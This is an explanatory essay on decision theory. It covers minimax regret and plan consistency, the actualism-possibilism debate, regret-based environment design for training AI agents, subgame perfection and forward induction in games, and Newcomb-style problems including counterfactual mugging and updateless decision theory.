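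Halpern and Leung reply that people do sometimes think this way. Someone considering a new job, for example, may compare it with what another career would have offered. They add that the resulting behaviour is arguably more rational, since the student stops procrastinating. They defend their rule as useful and do not say that agents who choose differently are irrational.

People do make such comparisons, but this does not show that they should. The point about procrastination is stronger. The student has learned nothing overnight, so it is hard to see why playing twice would now be a better plan than it was the day before. If she trusts minimax regret enough to plan by it, she has a reason not to let her own first step change which plan it ranks best.

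But her choice also depends on how far back the comparison goes. Suppose that last week she turned down a trip that would have been worth 9 if the exam was easy and 0 if it was hard. If the comparison includes the trip, the largest regret is 6 for playing and then studying, and 5 for playing on both days. She would then plan to play on both days, and would follow that plan. A fixed comparison set makes her consistent from the start of the problem, but the rule does not define when the problem starts. Halpern and Leung suggest that an agent might give recently lost options more weight than older ones. But the weights would then change over time, which could bring the reversals back.

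### Plans that the agent would abandon

The student could have studied on both days. It is less clear whether the comparison should include a plan that the agent could carry out but would not. Philosophers discuss such plans using the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith devised in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in an influential 1986 paper.

*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) gives a version in which a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If he agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If he declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If he agrees but doesn't write it, the student will get no job. He is able to write the review, but if he agreed, he would keep putting it off and never do it.

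Actualists believe what he ought to do now depends on what he would do later, so he should decline. Possibilists believe it depends on what he could do later, so he should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to him.

A drawback of possibilism is that if the professor follows its advice and agrees, he brings about the worst outcome. Possibilists answer that he ought to agree and write the review, but that if he isn't going to write it, he ought to decline. A friend who knows him well should also tell him to decline. Possibilists can accept this because giving this advice is the best thing the friend can do, even if the advice is strictly false.

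Actualism seems to give him two duties that he cannot fulfil together. Jackson and Pargetter accept that he ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and then write. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their defence, which is that he ought to say no only because he would not write if he said yes. If he did say yes and write, the duty to say no would not apply, and he would have done everything he ought to do.

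Jackson and Pargetter also separate the question of how to evaluate an option from the question of which options to compare it with. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) suggests that disagreement about which options to compare is merely about words, since everyone agrees which of any two options is better. That is plausible if each option's value is fixed, but it is not true for someone who minimises regret under uncertainty, because which option he picks can depend on which options he compares.

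Suppose the colleague who would review the paper instead may turn out to be helpful or misleading, and no comments at all are better than misleading ones:

| Plan | Helpful colleague | Misleading colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | 6 | 1 |
| Agree, don't write | 3 | 3 |
| Agree and write | 10 | 10 |

If the professor compares only the first two plans, declining has a largest regret of 2 and agreeing without writing has 3, so he declines. If he includes the third plan, declining has a largest regret of 9 and agreeing without writing has 7, so he agrees, even though he knows he will not write the review and the student will get no comments. It is hard to see why his choice should depend on a plan he knows he will not carry out.

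That suggests leaving out plans that the agent would abandon, as a sophisticated chooser does when deciding what to aim for. Smith proposed a test that could be used to identify these plans, under which someone is now able to do a thing later only if he would do it, given that he now wanted to. The plan to write the review belongs in the comparison if a firm decision today would get the professor to write it, but not if he would put it off whatever he decided today. Halpern and Leung leave open whether to drop such plans, though they note that doing so can make a large problem easier to solve.

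The debate usually assumes there is a definite fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* offers a solution for those who think free choice requires an open future. One could then ask how likely he is to write. If the colleague is certain to be helpful, agreeing is worth more on average than declining when the chance that he writes exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

The value of a path an agent has given up also depends on what the agent would have done on it. In *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Krähmer and Stone (2005) consider someone who became a lawyer but could have become a consultant. How much he regrets the choice depends on how hard he thinks he would have worked as a consultant. If he thinks he would have worked hard, doing badly as a lawyer will hurt more, so he works harder. Had he become a consultant, the same reasoning would have applied to how hard he thought he would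 have worked as a lawyer. Krähmer and Stone treat these possible selves as players in a game and look for a "regret equilibrium", in which each is right about what the other would do. Similarly, the exam student's lost plan is worth 7 only if she would have kept studying on the second day.

### Choosing training environments by regret

AI developers have to choose a comparison set when they use regret to decide what to train an agent on. A simulator can often generate many versions of a task, called levels, such as mazes with different walls. An agent that trains on random levels may rarely meet the ones it most needs to practise, but if it trains on the levels where it scores worst, many of them may be impossible to solve.

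*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proposed choosing levels by regret instead. An adversary looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of what some other policy could achieve, and the agent trains on those. An impossible maze has no regret, because no policy can solve it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) writes the regret of policy π on level θ as

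Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is the expected return and π′ is the reference policy. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone, the agent's policy minimises its largest regret. This is the student's rule, with levels in place of hard and easy exams.

The formula compares the agent with the best policy for each level, as if that policy knew which level it was in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can stop learning. In a T-shaped maze, the goal is at the left or right end, and the agent cannot see which. It gets 1 for picking the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. Its best worst-case strategy is to guess at random, which averages 0, while the best policy for each maze gets 1. The agent's regret is therefore 1, and practice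 cannot lower it. In ordinary mazes the reward is at most 0.9, so the regret is at most 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, and the agent hardly ever practises on the mazes it could learn to solve.

Minimax regret ranks a policy that guesses in T-mazes and solves ordinary mazes equally with one that guesses in T-mazes and fails everywhere else, because both have a largest regret of 1. Beukman and colleagues break such ties in stages. They first find a policy that minimises the largest regret, and fix its behaviour in every sequence of observations and actions that can arise on the levels the adversary chose. They then minimise the largest regret on the remaining levels without changing that behaviour, and repeat. The original guarantee still holds, and the largest regret on the remaining levels can only fall or stay the same.

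The test was a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. When the agent can see which lever is correct, it gets 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. When it can't, it gets 10 or −10. Guessing at random then earns about −9.7 on average, a regret of about 19.7, whereas an agent that always pulls a wrong lever when it can see the answer has a regret of only 2. With standard regret-based training, the agent almost never practised with the answer visible and did badly when it was. With the refined method, it pulled the correct lever every time it could see the answer.

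Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to cause the problem, and they note that it had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. In many benchmarks a single policy can do well on every level, so training can remove all the regret. Their method also requires knowing which sequences of observations could arise on which levels, and this is often impractical.

### Which reference policy?

Developers usually do not know the best policy for a level, so they need a substitute. The 2020 method trains a second agent, called the antagonist. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives the measured regret as the antagonist's return minus the main agent's. If the antagonist is weak, measured regret can be low even on a level where the main agent has a lot to learn.

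Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) compare two other reference points in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Their agent is a mouse that should learn to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. If the cheese is rarely elsewhere, this lowers the mouse's average return only slightly, but it causes high regret on the few levels where the cheese is elsewhere. They prove that a policy that nearly maximises average return can still pursue the wrong goal, while one that nearly minimises its largest regret must do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so it does not cover T-mazes.

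In their experiments, ordinary training on random levels taught the mouse to go to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. All the regret-based methods taught it to go to the cheese when the cheese was elsewhere in only 1% of levels. The most reliable versions used an algorithm that calculated the best possible return on each level.

Other versions used the best return the agent had ever achieved on that level. These worked less well, and in a harder task with keys and chests, one such method did worse than choosing levels at random. The levels that mattered most had few chests, so the agent seldom got a high return on them by chance. Suppose it could open three chests but has never opened more than one. If it opens one every time, its measured regret is 0 and its true regret is 2. Comparing the agent only with its own record misses the failures it has never avoided.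 The error can also persist, because the agent's behaviour affects which levels come next and those levels affect how it learns. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes this feedback loop.

Better estimates of regret may help. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that its new estimate does so better. Other researchers do without a reference policy. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) scores each level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The hidden levers, where guessing succeeds once in 64 tries, would therefore score low. But an agent that guesses in the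 T-mazes succeeds half the time, so they would get the highest possible score even though the agent has nothing more to learn from them.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses regret to create tasks for language models. A single model writes each task as a computer program, along with a hint, and then attempts the task with and without the hint. Regret is the model's average score with the hint minus its average score without it. It is high when the model solves the task only with the hint, and low when the model always solves the task or fails even with the hint. The reference policy is therefore the same model with a little more information.

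The largest model they trained averaged 58.3 on eight benchmarks, compared with 53.0 for the best alternative trained on a fixed set of tasks and 50.2 before training. Regret made up only 40% of the designer's reward, and the rest favoured tasks that the solver completed about half the time. The designer also drew on outside documents and a memory of earlier tasks.

Whether training can close the gap depends on what the hint contains. The model could learn to work out a strategy for itself, but a hint containing a random fact, such as the first letter of a hidden word, gives the reference policy an advantage that training cannot remove, as in the T-maze. Liu and colleagues tell the designer to give the key insight but not the exact answer, which reduces this risk. The same problem arises when someone uses regret to choose tests for a finished agent. If the reference policy has information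 the agent cannot get, the agent may have been unable to do any better on the tests with the highest regret.

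## Threats that are never carried out

The exam student's lost plan mattered because she went on comparing other plans with it. In a game, a move that nobody makes can matter because another player expects it. Suppose one firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself, and a second firm is thinking of entering. If the entrant stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 2. If it enters, the incumbent can start a price war, in which both lose 1, or accept the newcomer, in which case both earn 1. The entrant's payoff comes first in each cell:

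| | Incumbent would fight | Incumbent would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

Two cells are Nash equilibria, "enter, accept" and "stay out, fight". In the first, the entrant would be 1 worse off staying out, and the incumbent would be 2 worse off fighting. In the second, the entrant would be 1 worse off entering, and the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans to do. The threat does not have to be certain. If the incumbent would fight with probability α, entering is worth 1 − 2α on average. *Extensive Form Games* (Levin, 2002) points out that the entrant can therefore stay out whenever α is at least one half.

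The second equilibrium depends on a threat to fight that is never carried out. If the entrant did come in, the incumbent would accept, since that earns it 1 and fighting earns it −1. Mailath (2023), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior*, explains that the incumbent is indifferent between its two strategies only because its choice never arises. The same issue came up with the walker's newspaper. If it never forecast rain, a foolish instruction for that forecast would do her no harm. But she would not gain from it either, whereas the incumbent earns 2 instead of 1 if the entrant believes the threat.

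### Solving the part that nobody reaches

In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never reach. A subgame is a part of a game that starts at a single point, includes everything that can follow, and makes sense as a game by itself. The player who moves at the starting point must know that the game has reached it.

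The entry game has two subgames, the whole game and the part after entry. After entry, only the incumbent has a choice, and its best choice is to accept. "Stay out, fight" therefore fails the test, and "enter, accept" passes. Huntley and Troffaes based subtree perfectness for single agents on this idea.

Subgame perfection removes only threats that a player would not carry out. Mailath gives an example of one that survives. Two players play the following game twice, see each other's first choices, and add up their payoffs:

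| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |
| C | 9, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 6 |

In a single round, the row player would not stick to A against X, because C earns 9 rather than 8. But suppose both players expect to play B and Y in the second round if the row player starts with A, and C and Z otherwise. Starting with A then earns the row player 8 + 6 = 14, while starting with C earns 9 + 4 = 13. The row player therefore starts with A, and the players never use the punishment of C and Z. They would carry it out after any other start, because neither could gain by departing from C and Z in the second round.

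### Giving unreached choices some weight

Selten later decided that this test was too weak, because some unreached choices do not start a subgame. *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* calls the earlier use of the word "perfect" premature and introduces a stronger requirement. It supposes that players make every possible mistake, usually called a tremble, with some small probability. An equilibrium is perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of games with trembles as the probabilities of the trembles approach zero.

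In the entry game, suppose the entrant means to stay out but enters by mistake with probability ε. Planning to fight is worth 2(1 − ε) − ε = 2 − 3ε to the incumbent, and planning to accept is worth 2(1 − ε) + ε = 2 − ε. Accepting is better for any positive ε, however small. The entrant can therefore expect the incumbent to accept, apart from rare mistakes, so it enters. Trembles have this effect because they give every branch a positive probability, which was one of the conditions for whole plans and single actions to agree under expected utility.

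It matters whether players tremble once, in picking a whole strategy, or separately at each choice. Selten preferred separate trembles, as if a different agent with the same payoffs made each of a player's choices. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, note that trembles over whole strategies rule out every weakly dominated strategy, while separate trembles do not. A weakly dominated strategy never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. For example, someone can fill in a form herself or leave it to a colleague. Filling it in correctly is never worse than relying on him, and it is better if he slips, so relying on him is weakly dominated. But if she thinks she is more likely to slip than he is, she has a good reason to leave it to him.

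Explaining surprising moves as trembles also means treating each one as an accident that reveals nothing about the player, which is sometimes hard to believe. Suppose the incumbent has shops in twenty towns and faces a new entrant in each, one after another. In the last town it has no later entrants to deter, so it accepts. Everyone can foresee this, so it has no reason to fight in the nineteenth town either, and so on back to the first. On this reasoning, an entrant that has watched it fight fifteen times should still expect it to accept in the sixteenth town.

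Mailath gives a smaller example of the same difficulty, used here with one payoff cut from 1,000 to 12 to make it more persuasive. A man can stop at once and take 15, leaving a woman with nothing, or let her move. She can then stop, which gives him 20 and her 10, or hand the choice back to him. If she hands it back, he chooses between 10 for himself with 12 for her, and 9 for himself with 1 for her. By backward induction, he would take the 10, so she should hand the choice back, so he should stop at once and take 15. If he lets her move anyway, he seems to have given up 5, which gives her a reason to doubt that he would now take 10 rather than 9. She would have to be about 82% sure that he would take the 10 before handing him the choice. If she plays safe and stops, he gets 20, which is 5 more than he would have got by stopping at once.

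People do seem to have such doubts. Levin describes an experiment by Goeree and Holt in which the first player could take a safe 80 or trust the second player, who then chose between giving the first player 90 and giving him 20. The second player earned 70 for the first option and 68 for the second, so the subgame perfect choice was to trust. More than half of the first players took the 80. Trusting had a higher expected payoff only if the second player was at least 86% likely to choose the option that earned him 2 more.

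### Money that nobody burns

Under subgame perfection, players consider only what lies ahead. Under forward induction, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced, they also use a player's earlier moves to infer what she will do next. An unused option can therefore matter even when it threatens nobody.

Anna and Ben want to have dinner together but have to choose a restaurant separately. If both go to the Indian restaurant, Anna gets 3 and Ben gets 1. If both go to the Thai restaurant, she gets 1 and he gets 3. If they miss each other, both get 0. Before they choose, Anna can burn a banknote worth 1 to her while Ben watches. Ben's strategy has to cover both cases, so he has four. Anna's payoff comes first:

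| | Indian either way | Indian, but Thai if she burns | Thai, but Indian if she burns | Thai either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, Indian | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Keep, Thai | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Burn, Indian | 2, 1 | −1, 0 | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Burn, Thai | −1, 0 | 0, 3 | −1, 0 | 0, 3 |

Now remove weakly dominated strategies one step at a time:

1. "Burn, Thai" never does better than "keep, Indian" and usually does worse, so Anna will not use it.
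2. If Anna burns the note, she must therefore be going to the Indian restaurant. Ben drops both strategies that answer burning with Thai.
3. "Burn, Indian" now guarantees Anna 2, while "keep, Thai" can earn her at most 1. She drops "keep, Thai".
4. So Anna is going to the Indian restaurant even if she keeps the note. Ben drops "Thai, but Indian if she burns".
5. Ben will now go to the Indian restaurant whatever she does. Anna gets 3 by keeping the note and 2 by burning it, so she keeps it.

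Anna gets her favourite outcome because she could have burned money, although she never does. Subgame perfection alone does not guarantee this outcome. It also allows both to go to the Thai restaurant, with Ben planning to go there even if she burned the note, because meeting there is still an equilibrium of the game that follows the burning.

Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992) prove a general version in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*. It applies when the player who can burn money has a single favourite outcome, the other player would lose by departing from his part in it, and she can burn in small enough steps. In one of their games, the players get 90 each or 72 each if they match and nothing if they do not. Without burning, the first player can guarantee herself an average of 40 by choosing at random. Burning money and then aiming for 72 can be ruled out only if she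 burns at least 32. But if she burns that much, even the 90 leaves her with at most 58, so she might do better by keeping her money and settling for 72. Being able to burn only one fixed amount is therefore not enough, but the argument works if she can burn any multiple of some amount below 18.

Shimoji (2002), in *On forward induction in money-burning games*, gets the same outcome by reasoning through the game tree, with each player trying to explain the other's moves as rational. The result therefore does not depend on analyzing the game as a table.

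Ben-Porath and Dekel themselves point out that the argument is weaker if Ben has banknotes too. If both players can burn money in turn, whoever burns last has the advantage. If they can burn only at the same time, the argument may fail even when both want the same outcome. In another of Ben-Porath and Dekel's games, both players like the same outcome best, but elimination does not rule out that both burn money and then fail to cooperate.

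The steps also undermine one another. Ben drops the Thai replies in step 2 because Anna might burn the note, but step 5 concludes that she never will. Once he is sure of that, he has no reason to prefer one reply to burning over another, and step 3, which depends on his reply, no longer follows. Mailath describes this as a general problem with removing weakly dominated strategies. And if Anna did burn the note, contrary to the argument's conclusion, Ben might decide that she was confused rather than determined to eat Indian food.

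It seems reasonable for Ben to draw a conclusion if Anna actually burns money, since that takes only the first two steps of reasoning. Drawing a conclusion when she keeps the money takes four steps, and Ben has to believe that Anna has followed the first three too. In most laboratory experiments, players have gained little from merely having the option to burn money.

### Does the table contain everything that matters?

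Kohlberg and Mertens argued in 1986 that trees with the same table of strategies are equivalent, once strategies that always give the same payoffs are merged into one row or column. They concluded that a good solution should be the same for all such trees. This resembles Hammond's premise that the structure of a single agent's decision tree must be irrelevant. Selten took the opposite view in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept*, which calls the table an "inadequate representation" of the tree because it doesn't show which equilibria are subgame perfect.

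A pair of games in Mailath's book shows what is at stake. Their payoffs fit a baker who can open a café with a short or a full menu, and a coffee roaster who has to send a small or a large delivery. The roaster knows whether the café has opened but not which menu it has. The baker's payoff comes first:

| | Small delivery | Large delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Don't open | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Open, short menu | −1, 1 | 4, 0 |
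| Open, full menu | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |

In one tree, the baker first decides whether to open and then picks a menu. Opening starts a subgame in which the full menu always earns her 1 more than the short one, so the roaster should send a large delivery. The baker can then expect 5, so she opens.

In the other tree, the baker picks one of the three rows in a single step. The roaster can't tell which menu she has picked, so the only subgame is the whole game. "Don't open, small delivery" is now subgame perfect, because the baker would earn at most 0 by opening if the delivery were small. Trembles do not remove it either, because a small delivery is the roaster's best reply if the baker is more likely to open by mistake with the short menu than with the full one.

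It is hard to believe that this difference should matter, because the baker learns nothing between opening and choosing a menu and has the same options either way. Supporters of the table can solve both games at once. They remove the short menu because it is always worse than the full one. A large delivery is then at least as good for the roaster in every case, and the baker opens. Kohlberg and Mertens showed that one can do something similar with trembles by requiring worse mistakes to be much rarer. Any equilibrium that passes this test in the table is sensible in every tree with that table.

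Mailath states a theorem that if players always know everything that has happened, and no player gets the same payoff from two different endings, removing weakly dominated strategies from the table always leads to the same outcome as backward induction on the tree. In the entry game, this removes "fight" first, and the entrant then enters. The tree still makes the elimination easier. According to *An extensive game as a guide for solving a normal game*, a suitable tree gives information about how to carry it out that the table lacks.

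The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson objected in 1982, in a passage that Mailath quotes, that analyses of the table "inherently ignore the role of anticipated actions off the equilibrium path". The traditional defence of the table is that players could write down complete strategies in advance and hand them to a referee. But an incumbent that is certain the entrant will stay out loses nothing by handing in "fight", and it cannot reconsider afterwards. In the real market, it could reconsider as soon as the entrant arrived. The table can still give the right answer, but only with an extra rule, such as trembles or the removal of weakly dominated strategies, that makes the incumbent allow for the possibility of entry.

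The baker's case therefore supports Kohlberg and Mertens, because splitting one decision into two steps gives nobody new information or new options. Their position is less convincing when someone makes a choice because a player will be free to reconsider, as the incumbent is after entry.

### Threats that bind and strategies that others can see

If the incumbent can bind itself to fight before the entrant decides, and the entrant can see that it has done so, the entrant stays out and the incumbent earns 2 instead of 1. This does not contradict subgame perfection, because the game now has an extra move at the start. That move is worth 1 to the incumbent if the entrant makes no mistakes. If the entrant came in by mistake with probability ε, the bound incumbent would earn 2 − 3ε on average, which is still more than 1 as long as ε is below one third.

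A player can sometimes commit itself to a threat by spending money early. Suppose the incumbent pays 0.5 for extra capacity that raises its payoff from a price war by 2.5. After entry it would now get 1 by fighting and 0.5 by accepting, so it would fight. The entrant therefore stays out, and the incumbent earns 1.5 without ever using the capacity. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, makes a similar point about meritless lawsuits that people bring hoping to settle. A plaintiff who has already paid his lawyer has less to lose by going to trial, so his threat to do so is easier to believe.

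A commitment works only if the other player knows about it. If the incumbent secretly bound itself to fight, the entrant would come in as before and both would lose 1. Levin therefore treats an unobserved investment as if the firm had made it at the same time as its other choices.

In Levin's model, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Suppose production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If one firm chooses first and the other sees its output before choosing, the leader produces 1/2 and earns 1/8, while the follower produces 1/4 and earns 1/16.

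Judged as a single action, the leader's output of 1/2 is a mistake, because with the follower producing 1/4, the leader would earn more by producing 3/8. But the follower produces only 1/4 because it has seen the leader produce 1/2. If the leader could secretly change its output afterwards, a follower who knew this would produce more, and both would end up at 1/3 again. The leader does best by taking the follower's response into account when it chooses its output, and then being unable to change it. People are in much the same position when others can read their computer program before acting, or can reliably predict what they will choose.

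## Choosing when someone has predicted your strategy

The follower in Levin's model reacted to an output it could see. In other problems, someone predicts what the agent will do and acts on that prediction before the agent chooses. In the best known of these, Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor sets out two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. The opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

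Evidential decision theory treats an action as evidence about the world. Agents who take only the opaque box nearly always find the million, so the theory recommends doing that. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects. The choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, so taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, and the theory recommends taking both. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends taking both in versions someone could actually set up, and notes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus.

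In two related problems, the agent sees how things have turned out before it chooses. Causal and evidential theory then recommend the same action, but that action is not part of the best policy.

### Paying for a coin toss that is over

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines an honest and reliable predictor called Omega, which tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the money. The agent had never heard of the game before the toss and will never meet Omega again.

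A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 in advance, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. This conflict can arise even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If its predictions are right with probability q, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 in advance and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), so paying is the better policy whenever q is above 50.5%.

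In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game that they consider equivalent. Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it brings p down to 0, so she loses nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows her low cards, he can tell that any card she hides is high, and she loses a dollar. Showing only low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says 50%, and she loses 25 cents each time. This policy costs her 25 cents more when her card is low but saves her 75 cents when it is high.

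Bob needs no unusual powers, but his beliefs must depend on Alice's actual strategy. If he just assumes that everyone shows low cards, Alice loses a dollar by hiding one and gains nothing.

### A box that the agent can see is empty

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The small box always holds $1,000. The large box holds either $1 million or nothing, depending on a prediction of what the agent would do in a situation that varies between versions of the problem. Under the empty-box rule, the predictor fills the large box if the agent would leave the small box behind after seeing the large one empty. Under the full-box rule, the predictor fills it if the agent would leave the small box behind after seeing the large one full.

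A policy needs an instruction for each sight, so there are four. With a perfect predictor, they earn:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Empty-box rule | Full-box rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both | Take the small box | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Leave the small box | Take the small box | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

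Under the empty-box rule, the best policy is to leave the small box if the large one is empty and take both if it is full. An agent with this policy always finds the large box full, so it never carries out the instruction that earned it the million. Under the full-box rule, the same policy is the worst of the four, and an agent gets the million only by leaving the small box when the large one is full. AI researcher Abram Demski's essay *Coherent Care* states the full-box rule but then discusses an agent who sees an empty box, a mismatch that a reader objected to in the comments. The essay's argument fits the empty-box rule, which the rest of this discussion uses.

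If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent with the best policy earns an average of 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990. An agent that always takes everything it sees earns an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. But one time in a hundred, the agent with the best policy finds the large box empty, leaves the small one and gets nothing.

### Judging the action after the observation

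Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two theories in a way that shows why they agree here. Let s be a fact that the agent may not know, such as what is in a box, a an action, and e what the agent then receives. The value of the action is

causal: Σₛ P(s) Σₑ P(e | s, a) u(e)

evidential: Σₛ P(s | a) Σₑ P(e | s, a) u(e)

The only difference is that the evidential agent revises its belief about s in the light of its own action. Once it has seen the coin or the box, it already knows s, and its action has nothing to add. Both theories then value paying Omega at −$100 and refusing at 0. Both value taking the small box at $1,000 and leaving it at 0. (If the predictor is perfect, an agent that sees an empty box has no chance of leaving the small one, so the evidential formula gives no value for doing so. Any chance of error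 removes this difficulty.)

Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to problems with several steps and find that evidential theory then has two versions. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent treats its whole plan for the future as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.

An example about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats shows the difference between policy-evidential and action-evidential agents. In a simplified version, half of all agents are infected. The illness lowers an agent's utility by 10, and having a doctor remove the parasite lowers it by 4. Later the agent may meet a kitten, and petting it adds 1. Suppose that 80% of infected agents would pet the kitten, and 20% of healthy ones. Both kinds of evidential agent would leave it alone, because petting it would be evidence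 of infection. The policy-evidential agent counts its plan to leave the kitten alone as evidence of health from the start. It lowers its estimated chance of infection from 50% to 20%, expects a loss of 2 from the illness, and doesn't see the doctor. The action-evidential agent gets this evidence only if it meets a kitten. If that is unlikely, it expects a loss of nearly 5 and sees the doctor. That seems wiser, since planning to leave a kitten alone doesn't make the agent any healthier.

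The policy-evidential agent doesn't pay Omega, because it still takes account of everything it has seen and follows only plans that it will go on endorsing at each later step. In another example, the agent may look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing. Evidential agents of both kinds would take both boxes once they had looked, so they prefer not to look. Like the gambler who would pay to bet before the hint, they do better without free information. One question in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which uses such problems to compare language models, is whether someone about to play the transparent version should wear a sleep mask.

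Causal theory has only one sequential version. Everitt and colleagues prove that it makes no difference whether a causal agent considers its next action or its whole future policy, because an intervention on a later action gives no evidence about what comes before it. A causal agent can still gain by committing itself in advance. In another example, it can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both of Newcomb's boxes. If the predictor has not yet made its prediction, the causal agent signs and ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000. The evidential agents don't need the contract because they would take one box anyway.

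### Judging the policy before the observation

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) tells the agent to choose a policy using the beliefs it had before it observed anything. As *Updateless Decision Theory*, a short reference page, explains, the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility by the agent's prior beliefs:

choose π to maximise Σₒ P(o | π) u(o)

Here o ranges over outcomes, and P gives the agent's prior probabilities. The agent then uses its observation to look up what the policy prescribes, but not to choose the policy itself. An updateless agent therefore pays Omega, and it leaves the small box when the large one is empty.

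An updateless agent goes further than a resolute one. A resolute player at Raiffa's urn sticks to a plan she has made. The agent that Omega asks for $100 never made a plan for this game, so if it is updateless, it follows the plan it would have made if it had thought about the game in time.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) use a blackmail example to argue for choosing policies. A researcher can predict an AI stock-trading agent from its source code, and has written a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if the agent is sure to pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a causal agent would pay, and the researcher releases the virus. If the agent would refuse, the researcher doesn't release the virus and the agent never faces the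 demand. Refusing works like the incumbent's threat to fight, except that the agent doesn't have to bind itself, because the researcher can already read its policy from the source code.

Soares and Fallenstein argue more generally that an agent that chooses policies never does worse than one that judges its actions after each observation, and sometimes does better. It can always pick the policy that reacts to each observation as a causal or evidential agent would, and it can also follow the best policy when that requires actions the other agent would reject. This is true on average over everything that might happen, so someone who has seen the coin land tails and no longer cares about that average has no new reason to pay.

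Choosing policies is also not enough if the agent considers only physical effects. Suppose the researcher has already copied the agent's original code, and the agent can then alter itself to always refuse to pay. A causal agent declines because the researcher is studying the copy, which the alteration won't affect, and because refusing will cost $50 million more than paying if the virus comes anyway. If the agent were certain that the virus was coming, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the alteration.

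UDT therefore also has the agent treat its choice as the output of an algorithm, so that anything running the same algorithm makes the same choice. The agent can then expect the copy to refuse as well. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of this. An algorithm has only one output for a given input, so it is unclear what would follow if it had a different one.

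AI safety researchers are interested in UDT partly because a system whose later choices conflict with its earlier plans has a reason to rewrite itself, and such changes are risky. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which agents using versions of UDT would keep their properties over time.

### One question or two?

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks we can evaluate acts and characters separately. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In a passage quoted in *Coherent Care*, MacAskill holds that defecting can be the right action even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates.

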